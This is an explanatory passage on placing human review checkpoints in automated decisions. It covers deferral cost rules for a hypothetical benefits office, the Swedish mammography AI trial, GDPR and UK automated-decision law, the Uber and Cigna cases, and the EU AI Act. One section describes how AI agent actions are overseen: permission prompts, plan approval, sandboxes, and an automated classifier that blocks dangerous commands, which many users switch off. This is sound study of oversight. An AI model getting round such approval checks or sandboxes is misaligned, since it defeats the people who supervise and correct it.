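Suppose e is the chance that the model is wrong about a case, L is the cost of a wrong decision, and c is the cost of a review. If the system settles the case, the expected cost is e × L. If a perfect reviewer decides instead, the cost is c. Referral is cheaper when:

e > c ÷ L

If a wrong decision costs ten times as much as a review, the office should refer a claim to a reviewer when the chance of model error exceeds 10%. This is a version of Chow's rule, a standard result that *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) applies to medical scans.

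Reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong about a share r of the cases they decide, a referral costs c + r × L, and the condition becomes:

e > c ÷ L + r

If reviewers err 5% of the time, review is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being wrong is above 15%, rather than 10%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves the same result in terms of the model's chance of being right, which must be below 85% in this example. It follows that no single confidence threshold suits every decision, and that a review is never worthwhile if it costs as much as the mistake it might prevent.

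The rule has an awkward result at the benefits office. The model is wrong about 2% of low-band claims, 10% of middle-band claims and 5% of high-band claims. None of these average error rates exceeds 15%, so the system would refuse high-band claims automatically under the rule.

The rule gives this answer because it treats all mistakes as equally costly. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) lets the two kinds of mistake have different costs, both when the model makes them and when the reviewer does. Suppose a wrongful payment still costs 10 but a wrongful refusal costs 50. The expected cost per claim is then:

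| Band | Automatic, every mistake costs 10 | Review, every mistake costs 10 | Automatic, wrongful refusal costs 50 | Review, wrongful refusal costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| High | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Now only the high band should go to reviewers. Reviewers who err 5% of the time would catch 285 of the middle band's 300 ineligible claims, but they would also wrongly refuse 135 of its 2,700 eligible claimants.

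In the high band, the reviewers make as many mistakes as the model would, about 100 a month. However, the model's mistakes would all be wrongful refusals, while the reviewers would make about five wrongful refusals and 95 wrongful payments. With these numbers, review is worth the reviewers' time if a wrongful refusal does more than about three times as much harm as a wrongful payment.

### What the rule assumes

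Above all, the rule assumes that the model's stated confidence is accurate. The office's raw scores put the average chance of error in the middle band at 16%, just over the 15% threshold, but the true figure is 10%. If the office applied the simple rule to that average, it would refer all 3,000 claims and spend 600 hours a month on reviews that cost more than they save. Overconfidence is more dangerous because claims that need human review would not get it.

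The confidence also has to apply to the whole decision. Suppose software reads 20 fields from a claimant's documents and is 99% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A claim's risk of error can therefore exceed the threshold for referral even when the risk for each field is below it.

Another assumption is that reviewers' mistakes are independent of the model's. A reviewer who refuses every high-band claim is also wrong only 5% of the time, but on exactly the same claims as the model. That reviewer would wrongly refuse all 100 eligible claimants in the band instead of five, and the review would add cost without correcting anything. Automation bias makes some overlap likely, so an office should measure how often reviewers correct the model's errors as well as their overall accuracy.

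The costs are also judgements. Staff can time a review, but somebody has to decide how bad it is to refuse a person the money they live on. The rule at least requires the office to state that judgement, which would stay hidden if the office chose a threshold by habit.

### When referrals outgrow the reviewers

The rule treats the cost of a review as fixed, which is true only while reviewers have time to spare. At the benefits office, 2,000 referrals at 12 minutes each take 400 hours. If drift raises referrals to 3,000, as in the earlier example, and the staff stays the same, reviewers have only 8 minutes for each claim.

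*Queue & AI* (2026) models the chance that an error survives a review as falling exponentially with the time spent. If 5% of the model's errors survive a 12-minute review, then 0.05^(8 ÷ 12), or about 14%, survive an eight-minute one. The effect on claimants depends on why referrals rose:

| Month | Referrals | Minutes per claim | Eligible claims referred | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
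| Usual | 2,000 | 12 | 100 | 5 |
| More claims of the usual high-band kind | 3,000 | 8 | 150 | 20 |
| Payroll fault moves 1,000 low-band claims | 3,000 | 8 | 1,080 | 147 |

The checkpoint is least effective in the month when claimants need it most. The formula could understate the loss, because opening a file takes the same few minutes no matter how little time the reviewer has left to read it.

Reviewers could keep spending 12 minutes on each claim, but then 1,000 claims would go unreviewed each month. After three months, new claimants would be waiting behind six weeks of work. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes this delay in the burden of a referral, which depends on the current length of the queue. In a busy month, the threshold for referral should rise so that reviewers spend their time on claims where they can prevent the most harm.

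The office then needs a rule for the claims that nobody reaches. If the extra 1,000 are ordinary high-band claims, paying them automatically would mean about 950 wrongful payments, but if they come from the payroll fault, refusing them automatically would mean 980 wrongful refusals. The scores look the same in both cases. The safest response is to borrow reviewers from other work while someone finds out why referrals rose. A dashboard that shows available review hours per referral can prompt this on the same day.

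### The Swedish mammography trial

Few organisations have run randomised trials of where to put a checkpoint, but researchers in Sweden ran one in breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, which uses a lot of scarce expertise. The researchers tested whether AI could identify the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

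*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a 2023 interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a screening procedure that used an AI system. The system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. Radiologists could see the score. For scans scored 8 or higher, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the scan without the marks. They were told to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false alarms.

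Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
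|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The interim analysis covered about 80,000 of the women. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 versus 83,231), or about 1.16 per woman instead of 2.08. These counts include readings at meetings where radiologists discussed difficult scans.

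The trial is good evidence that the new arrangement found more cancers at screening with far less reading. It doesn't establish that interval cancers fell, because although the observed rate was 12% lower, the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. That result met the researchers' goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher.

The detection percentages also need careful interpretation. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, while interval cancers numbered 82 and 93. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the others might have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm. The trial cannot distinguish between these cases. Sánchez (2026) points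 out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The result may not transfer even to other screening programmes. All the reading took place at one Swedish site, with one maker's X-ray machines and one AI system. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read scans alone. A new machine could also change the scores, as a software upgrade did at the British clinic, where it tripled the share of women flagged for recall. The trial introduced the new reading arrangement and the marks on suspicious areas together in the AI group, so it does not show how much each contributed.

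Other trials used AI at different points in the process. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection was no worse. In a Korean programme with one radiologist per scan, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. The review calculates a combined result for these and the Swedish trial but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

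The benefits office differs more from the Swedish trial, in which at least one radiologist read every scan. The trial therefore provides no evidence on whether 8,000 claims can safely go through without human review. To match the trial, the office would have to review all 10,000 claims and then the riskiest 1,000 a second time, which would take 2,200 hours a month instead of 400. Radiologists also see the same image that the model scores, while a benefits reviewer may need a payslip that is not in the file.

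### Approval points for AI agents

Sign-off points are harder to place for an AI agent because a single task can involve dozens of actions. Suppose the benefits office uses an agent to prepare its 2,000 referred claims, and the agent takes 40 actions on each, such as opening payslips, correcting an address and drafting a letter. Two of the 40 are consequential, namely changing the claimant's record and sending the letter.

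| What a person approves | Approvals a month | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 80,000 | A bad step before it happens | Mistakes approved out of habit |
| Consequential or irreversible actions | 4,000 | A wrong record or letter | Harm that builds up from small steps |
| A plan in advance | 2,000 | The wrong goal or method | Surprises during the work |

At ten seconds each, approving every action would take 222 hours a month and leave little time to think about each one. Approving only consequential actions takes far less time, but someone has to classify the actions correctly. Sending a letter to a claimant may be routine, but it discloses private information if the address is out of date. Approving a plan lets a person judge the steps together, and it works best if the agent has to ask again whenever it departs from the plan.

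Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple model of how much to approve. Let a be the share of actions without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β the extent to which errors spread through later unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is:

T(a) = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

If the harm (h) is greater than the cost of a review (c), a person should review everything. If h is smaller than c and errors spread, the share to leave unreviewed that minimizes total cost is (c − h) ÷ (2βh), up to a maximum of 100%. With β = 1.5, this share is 78% when h is 0.3 times c but only 8% when h is 0.8 times c. The model gives a reason to put more checkpoints on an agent whose mistakes spread. But nobody has estimated its parameters for a real agent, and it assumes that reviewers catch every error.

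According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming tool approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The 97% alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, rather than because they have spotted a danger. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a stream of small requests.

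Many users also remove the checkpoint. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Experienced users rely less on manual approval and interrupt more often than new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the tool run without manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. New users interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted around 9%. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have moved from being a gate to being a switch. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as active monitoring, but an interruption rate does not measure how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt.

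The company also had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). These are a model's estimates for one company's customers, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. If they are roughly right, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would mean asking a person about fewer than 1% of actions. However, a reversible action can still cause harm, as when the office stops a payment for a month and then restores it.

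An alternative is to give the agent fewer powers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that prevents dangerous actions, so the user has less to approve. The drawback is that someone has to configure each new capability. The benefits office could let its agent read files and draft letters but give it no means of sending them.

Software can also do the first check. In August 2026 Anthropic began making this the default in Claude Code for several of its subscription plans. A second model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If the tool can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and the automated check blocked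 89%. Of the 116 commands the software missed, people stopped only six. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result, but routine human approval added very little as a second check. The company still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

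## When does the law count a human review as real?

In the European Union and Britain, human sign-off can change which rules apply to a decision. If software alone refuses a claim, the claimant has special rights, but those rights mostly do not apply if a person refuses it after a real review. Organisations therefore have a reason to describe their checkpoints as real, and courts and regulators have had to work out when to believe them.

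### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 covers a decision that meets three conditions, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing.
- It has a legal effect on the person, or an effect of similar significance.

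Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and refusing an online credit application is a GDPR example of a similarly significant effect. An organisation may make such decisions automatically only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

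Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines issued in 2017, EU data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely approve the system's outputs. The authorities also interpreted the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects.

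In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to organisations that only supply a score. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the court held that a bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the benefits office bought its scores from a contractor and its reviewers followed them closely, the contractor might also have to comply with Article 22.

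### Britain's Article 22A

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 of its version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, which would affect an office that decides disability claims.

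The new law also defines the key term. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explains how it would apply this definition in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

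- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, output, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

These criteria apply to every decision, and the review has to come before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. The ICO also expects organisations to record how the person took part.

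Here is how the draft would probably apply at the benefits office:

| What happens | Meaningful involvement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer reads the file, checks the payslips and refuses the claim | Yes | The reviewer weighs the evidence and can change the result |
| A reviewer sees a high score and clicks "refuse" | No | Nobody assesses the decision |
| The software refuses a claim that no reviewer has opened within ten days | No | Nobody is involved before the refusal |
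| The software pays 8,000 claims, and auditors check 400 of them later | No | Most claims get no check, and the others get one too late |
| The director chooses the thresholds | No | The choice comes before any particular claim |
| A person reconsiders a refusal after an appeal | Not in the original refusal | The review comes after the refusal took effect |

In the fourth row, the 8,000 automatic payments would also be solely automated decisions under Article 22A, because the draft lists approving a benefit, as well as refusing one, among decisions with a legal effect. The office would owe those claimants the safeguards despite its random audit. This burden is fairly light because few people contest a payment, though some will think the amount is too low.

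Some automatic refusals might fall outside the rule. The ICO does not treat software as making a decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Automatically refusing anyone whose declared savings exceed the legal limit might count as applying such a rule. Refusing someone based on a score would not, because the score is an evaluation of that person.

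The guidance does not appear to be final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and on 13 November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The final version will inform a statutory code of practice, which ICO must prepare under regulations in force since 12 May (Burges Salmon, *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, 2026). The five criteria could still change, although the statutory definition is already binding.

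### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, the largest penalty in this area. It found that Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without any human involvement.

Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts for two reasons, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The software temporarily deactivated an account if it flagged possible fraud or if the driver's customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little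 about these automatic decisions.

The fraud signals included unnecessary detours to inflate a fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A person might have reached a different conclusion, because a detour on a map may be due to fraud or a closed road, and a driver can often explain which.

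Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and all fraud suspensions, and the Dutch authority has not published a total.

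The length of a suspension matters less in law than Uber's reply might suggest. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' original complaint, states that the temporary deactivations counted as automated decisions too, because drivers whose accounts are blocked cannot earn. At least in these regulators' view, an organisation has placed its checkpoint too late if it lets software stop someone's income on suspicion and has a person investigate afterwards.

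Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, compared with a legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and there was no final ruling by 8 October 2026. A court could settle the factual disagreement about permanent deactivations with evidence of who made each decision. The Dutch authority says the violations have stopped.

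### A review that Uber could not prove

An earlier case was harder because Uber had a formal human review procedure. Four drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspected fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated and two employees had to agree before an account was closed. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account and found "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

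In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. The court found that Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The translation is from Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the team worked in Kraków, and the court had no examples or figures showing that it had talked to drivers after a temporary block and decided their cases on the basis of those conversations.

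The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the interview made human intervention plausible enough for the court. The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the other three drivers or let them give their side.

All four cases involved the same company and written procedure, so the outcomes differed because of what Uber could show about each case. Uber's failure to explain how its employees had influenced the decisions was enough for the court, which did not need to establish that the Kraków team had clicked through the alerts without reviewing them. An interview leaves evidence that someone sought information the software did not have, but it is imperfect evidence of a real review because the interviewer may have already decided or may lack the power to change the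 result.

A benefits office that defended its refusals with a process chart would be in much the same position as Uber. A stronger file would contain a reviewer's note recording that the payroll record showed no wages, that the claimant had sent payslips, and whether the employer had confirmed them.

The case also affected the drivers' right to an explanation, because the court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding all information about its fraud detection. *Uber fined after 'robo-firing' drivers* (Faragher, 2023) reports that in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the appeal court's order, plus €4,000 for each further day.

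However, the appeal court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises that reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person finally makes. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. Under the Amsterdam reading, claimants would have to show that the review was nominal before they had a right to know how the score worked, and they would need information from the office to show this. The EU's AI Act reduces this problem for systems it classes as high-risk by including a right to an explanation that also covers decisions people make with the system's help.

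### Red, amber and green applicants

Reviewers can give some people a real review and others a nominal one on the same day. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO found this in recruitment after engaging with over 30 employers. Most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions, since a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through, but the evidence suggested otherwise.

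In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green and shows the manager the applicant's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green applicants, reads some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button for each one.

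An employer that wants to know whether its reviews are real has to look at each colour separately. Suppose there are 200 applicants, and the manager spends ten minutes on each of 40 green applications, five minutes on each of 40 amber ones and five seconds on each of 120 red ones. The average is about three minutes, which might look respectable in an audit, yet the tool effectively rejected 120 people, 60% of the total. The manager might also turn down half of the green applicants, which would produce a reasonable overall rate of disagreement with the tool even if every red applicant was still rejected.

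The ICO gives employers two lawful options. They can make sure that a person meaningfully reviews every applicant, or they can accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. Applicants are worst off when an employer provides no safeguards because it believes its managers review everyone, but the managers read only the top of the list. Applicants further down the list then get no review and have no way to ask for one.

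That situation may be common. In a survey of organisations that use AI, 84% reported checking automated output and only 2% reported no oversight, according to ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). Only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. ICO infers that true use is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But its recruitment findings suggest that some organisations automate decisions without realising it, which could also explain the low figure. The survey figures cannot distinguish between these explanations because they record what organisations believe about their own reviews.

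The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement work in 2027, according to *Automated Recruitment*, a post on the blog of the compliance company Privacy Track. The post also describes an easily overlooked form of automatic rejection, in which a tool hides low-ranked applicants from the recruiter's default view. This may decide the outcome of their applications without recording a rejection.

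### Cigna's bulk denials

Time records also helped expose a case outside data protection law. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the US health insurer Cigna. The software checked each claim against a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for the diagnosis. It sent claims that did not match to company doctors, who could sign denials in batches. ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

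An average of 1.2 seconds per denial, if accurate, rules out a real review for nearly everybody. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours in total. If the doctors had spent all of that time reading files for five minutes each, they could have read 1,200 of them, or 0.4%. A three-minute average would not establish that anyone received a real review either, because an average can hide large differences between cases, as in the hiring example.

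Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payment for routine procedures and pointed out that the review happened after treatment and so did not prevent care. Patients could still get an unexpected bill. The software's matching list may also be accurate, in which case a careful reading would have led to many of the same denials, but that would not show that the doctors who signed them had reviewed the claims.

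Patients sued in California in July 2023, arguing that their insurance plans had promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but an algorithm decided instead. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The lawsuit shows that a nominal review can cause legal trouble even without a rule like Article 22, because an organisation may have promised its customers a human decision.

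### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 22 covers individual decisions, while the EU's AI Act regulates the systems behind them. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many used for public benefits, credit scoring, hiring, education and medicine. The Act divides these duties between the *provider*, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A benefits office that buys a model is a deployer. If it builds its own, it is usually both.

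| Article | Main duty | Who carries it out | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | Provider | A log of each score and the model version |
| 14 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Reviewers can override a score, and a manager can stop the system |
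| 26 | Competent, trained people with authority oversee the system, and the deployer monitors its use and keeps the logs | Deployer | Named reviewers, a dashboard and stored records |
| 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs in use | Provider | The supplier gathers error reports from every office that uses the model |

Articles 26 and 72 depend on each other. The provider cannot tell whether a particular claimant was eligible, and the office deploying the system may not know that ten other offices have the same fault. The office must tell the provider about serious incidents and risks it finds, and must suspend use when the system presents such a risk. A dashboard is an obvious way for the office to monitor the system, though the Act does not require one.

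The logging duty has gaps that matter for human review. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, but a benefits appeal can take longer. Article 12 also mainly covers events in the system. It specifically requires a record of who verified the results only for certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The benefits office could therefore keep a complete log of scores that doesn't show whether any reviewer opened a payslip.

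Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do. They should be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. For some systems, a duty manager who watches the dashboard and can halt payments might be enough, because oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The exception is again remote identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, subject to exemptions in areas such as policing and border control. In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch is usually enough under Article 14, whereas the test under Article 22 of the GDPR is whether there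 is a gate.

The office could therefore satisfy one law and breach the other. With good dashboards, trained staff and a stop button, it might meet Article 14 but still be making solely automated decisions under Article 22 if it let software refuse claims. It might instead satisfy Article 22 but breach Article 14 if its reviewers were careful but could neither interpret nor stop the model.

Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, argues that the Act presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in overseers, who have to monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop. They want evidence about when human involvement works, instead of an assumption that it does. The wording of Article 14 partly addresses their objection, because it requires that overseers be enabled to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate".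 But enabling someone to notice an error is a much weaker requirement than ensuring they notice it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so a benefits office in the EU needs to know now whether its reviews count as real.

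### American agencies and banks

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22, but federal agencies have rules for their own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For these high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before launch, assess its effects, monitor it in use, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply. After that, they must stop using a system that falls short unless a senior official grants a waiver.

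Human review can take a decision outside Article 22, but under the memorandum a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency therefore cannot avoid testing and monitoring by adding a reviewer, so it has less reason to exaggerate how much its reviewers do. However, the memorandum sets no test like the ICO's for when oversight is real, and it leaves much of the judgement to the agencies that run the systems.

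US bank supervisors have long dealt with the related problem of whether anyone in a bank really questions its models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to find a model's faults and influential enough to get them fixed. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A junior analyst who finds a serious error but cannot delay the launch has the incentives and competence but lacks the influence.

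Effective challenge applies to the model as a whole, not to each loan, so it would not make a nominal loan review meaningful. But SR 11-7 also treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved a model's results, as evidence that the model probably needed work. A bank that followed this advice had to record overrides and compare them with how the loans later performed. The same records could reveal reviewers who never disagreed with the model. As supervisory guidance, SR 11-7 did not give borrowers a right to a human decision.

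### What would prove compliance?

The rules call for different evidence because they address different things. The last column gives examples of useful evidence, which the rules do not always specify.

| Rule | What has to be real | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person's influence on this decision, or else a legal exception and any safeguards it requires | Case notes, contact with the person, proof that the reviewer could change the result |
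| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A person's involvement in this decision, or else the safeguards | The same, plus training records and working routes to contest a decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People's ability to oversee the system | Tests in which overseers try to find and correct errors |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 26 and 72 | Records and monitoring by deployer and provider | Logs, dashboards, incident reports and a monitoring plan |
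| M-25-21 | Risk controls on a high-impact use | Test results, impact assessments, monitoring reports and appeals |
| SR 11-7 (2011) | Independent challenge to the model | Faults that reviewers found and changes that followed |

The first two rules apply to each refusal, so averages are not enough to show compliance. Suppose the benefits office can show that its reviewers override 5% of high-band scores and spend an average of 12 minutes on each claim. This makes it more likely that any one claimant received a real review, but the office also needs a record from that claimant's file. A regulator would want the averages as well as the record, because a convincing note in one file does not show that the reviewer read the other 199 that month.

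A low override rate is ambiguous too. In the benefits office's high band, 95% of claims are ineligible, so careful reviewers should agree with the model most of the time. Zero overrides in 2,000 claims would be suspicious, because about 100 of those claims should be eligible. In a month with only 20 referrals, zero overrides would be unremarkable, since about 36% of batches that size would contain no eligible claims.

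Compliance with Article 14 is harder to test than compliance with the others. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two approaches. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to see whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but an organisation can tick every box while its reviewers approve whatever the model recommends. The Polish advisers would have passed at least one item because they had the power to override their algorithm, even though they rarely had the time or support to do so.

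The alternative is to measure whether oversight works. Overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad output, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can do this with seeded test cases. Langer and colleagues also suggest experiments that compare designs, for example to see which kind of explanation helps people find errors.

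These tests need staff who understand experiments, and small companies may not be able to afford such tests. Results from one setting may not carry over to another, because a hiring manager needs different skills from someone who watches a self-driving car for hours. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, such as whether to do so after each software update or for each new reviewer.

Even a well-run test has no official pass mark. Suppose the benefits office gives its reviewers 50 eligible claims that the model has wrongly scored as high, and they correctly pay 40. The detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it does not specify whether 80% is enough or whether the office would need to show that the true rate is above some minimum. The test also needs ineligible claims,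 because reviewers who paid every claim would have a detection rate of 100%.

Some things Article 14 protects are harder to score than eligibility. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that can conflict. "Awareness" of automation bias is a state of mind, and a reviewer may define the term correctly in a quiz but still defer to the model at work.

Langer and colleagues propose using a checklist, then running empirical tests where its results are unclear. This would save money, but it could miss the most worrying organisations, those with clear paperwork and nominal reviews. An auditor could instead test the systems that might do the most harm, plus a few chosen at random, whatever their checklists show.

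European standards bodies are working on more concrete criteria. Langer and colleagues warn that until these exist, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and an organisation could justify its choice afterwards as the best available. The benefits office can at least avoid justifying its own choice that way if, before the test, it writes down the detection rate it expects, the number of wrongful payments it will accept, and who must change the checkpoint if reviewers fall short.

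## Do reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

The rules on human review are based on the assumption that a person with enough time, training and authority will notice when a model is wrong. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. Reviewers often follow wrong advice when they have only the information the model has, but some professionals make better decisions when they combine a model's score with their own information. Reviewers also override correct output, so an office that counts only the errors they catch will overestimate the value of review.

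In a laboratory, researchers know the right answers and can plant errors, but the participants' decisions affect nobody's benefits or health. Researchers who study real decisions often don't know the right answer, and it would be unethical for them to show reviewers a deliberately wrong score for a real person. They therefore mostly compare what happens with and without the model, which gives only indirect evidence of whether reviewers catch errors.

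### Child protection in Colorado

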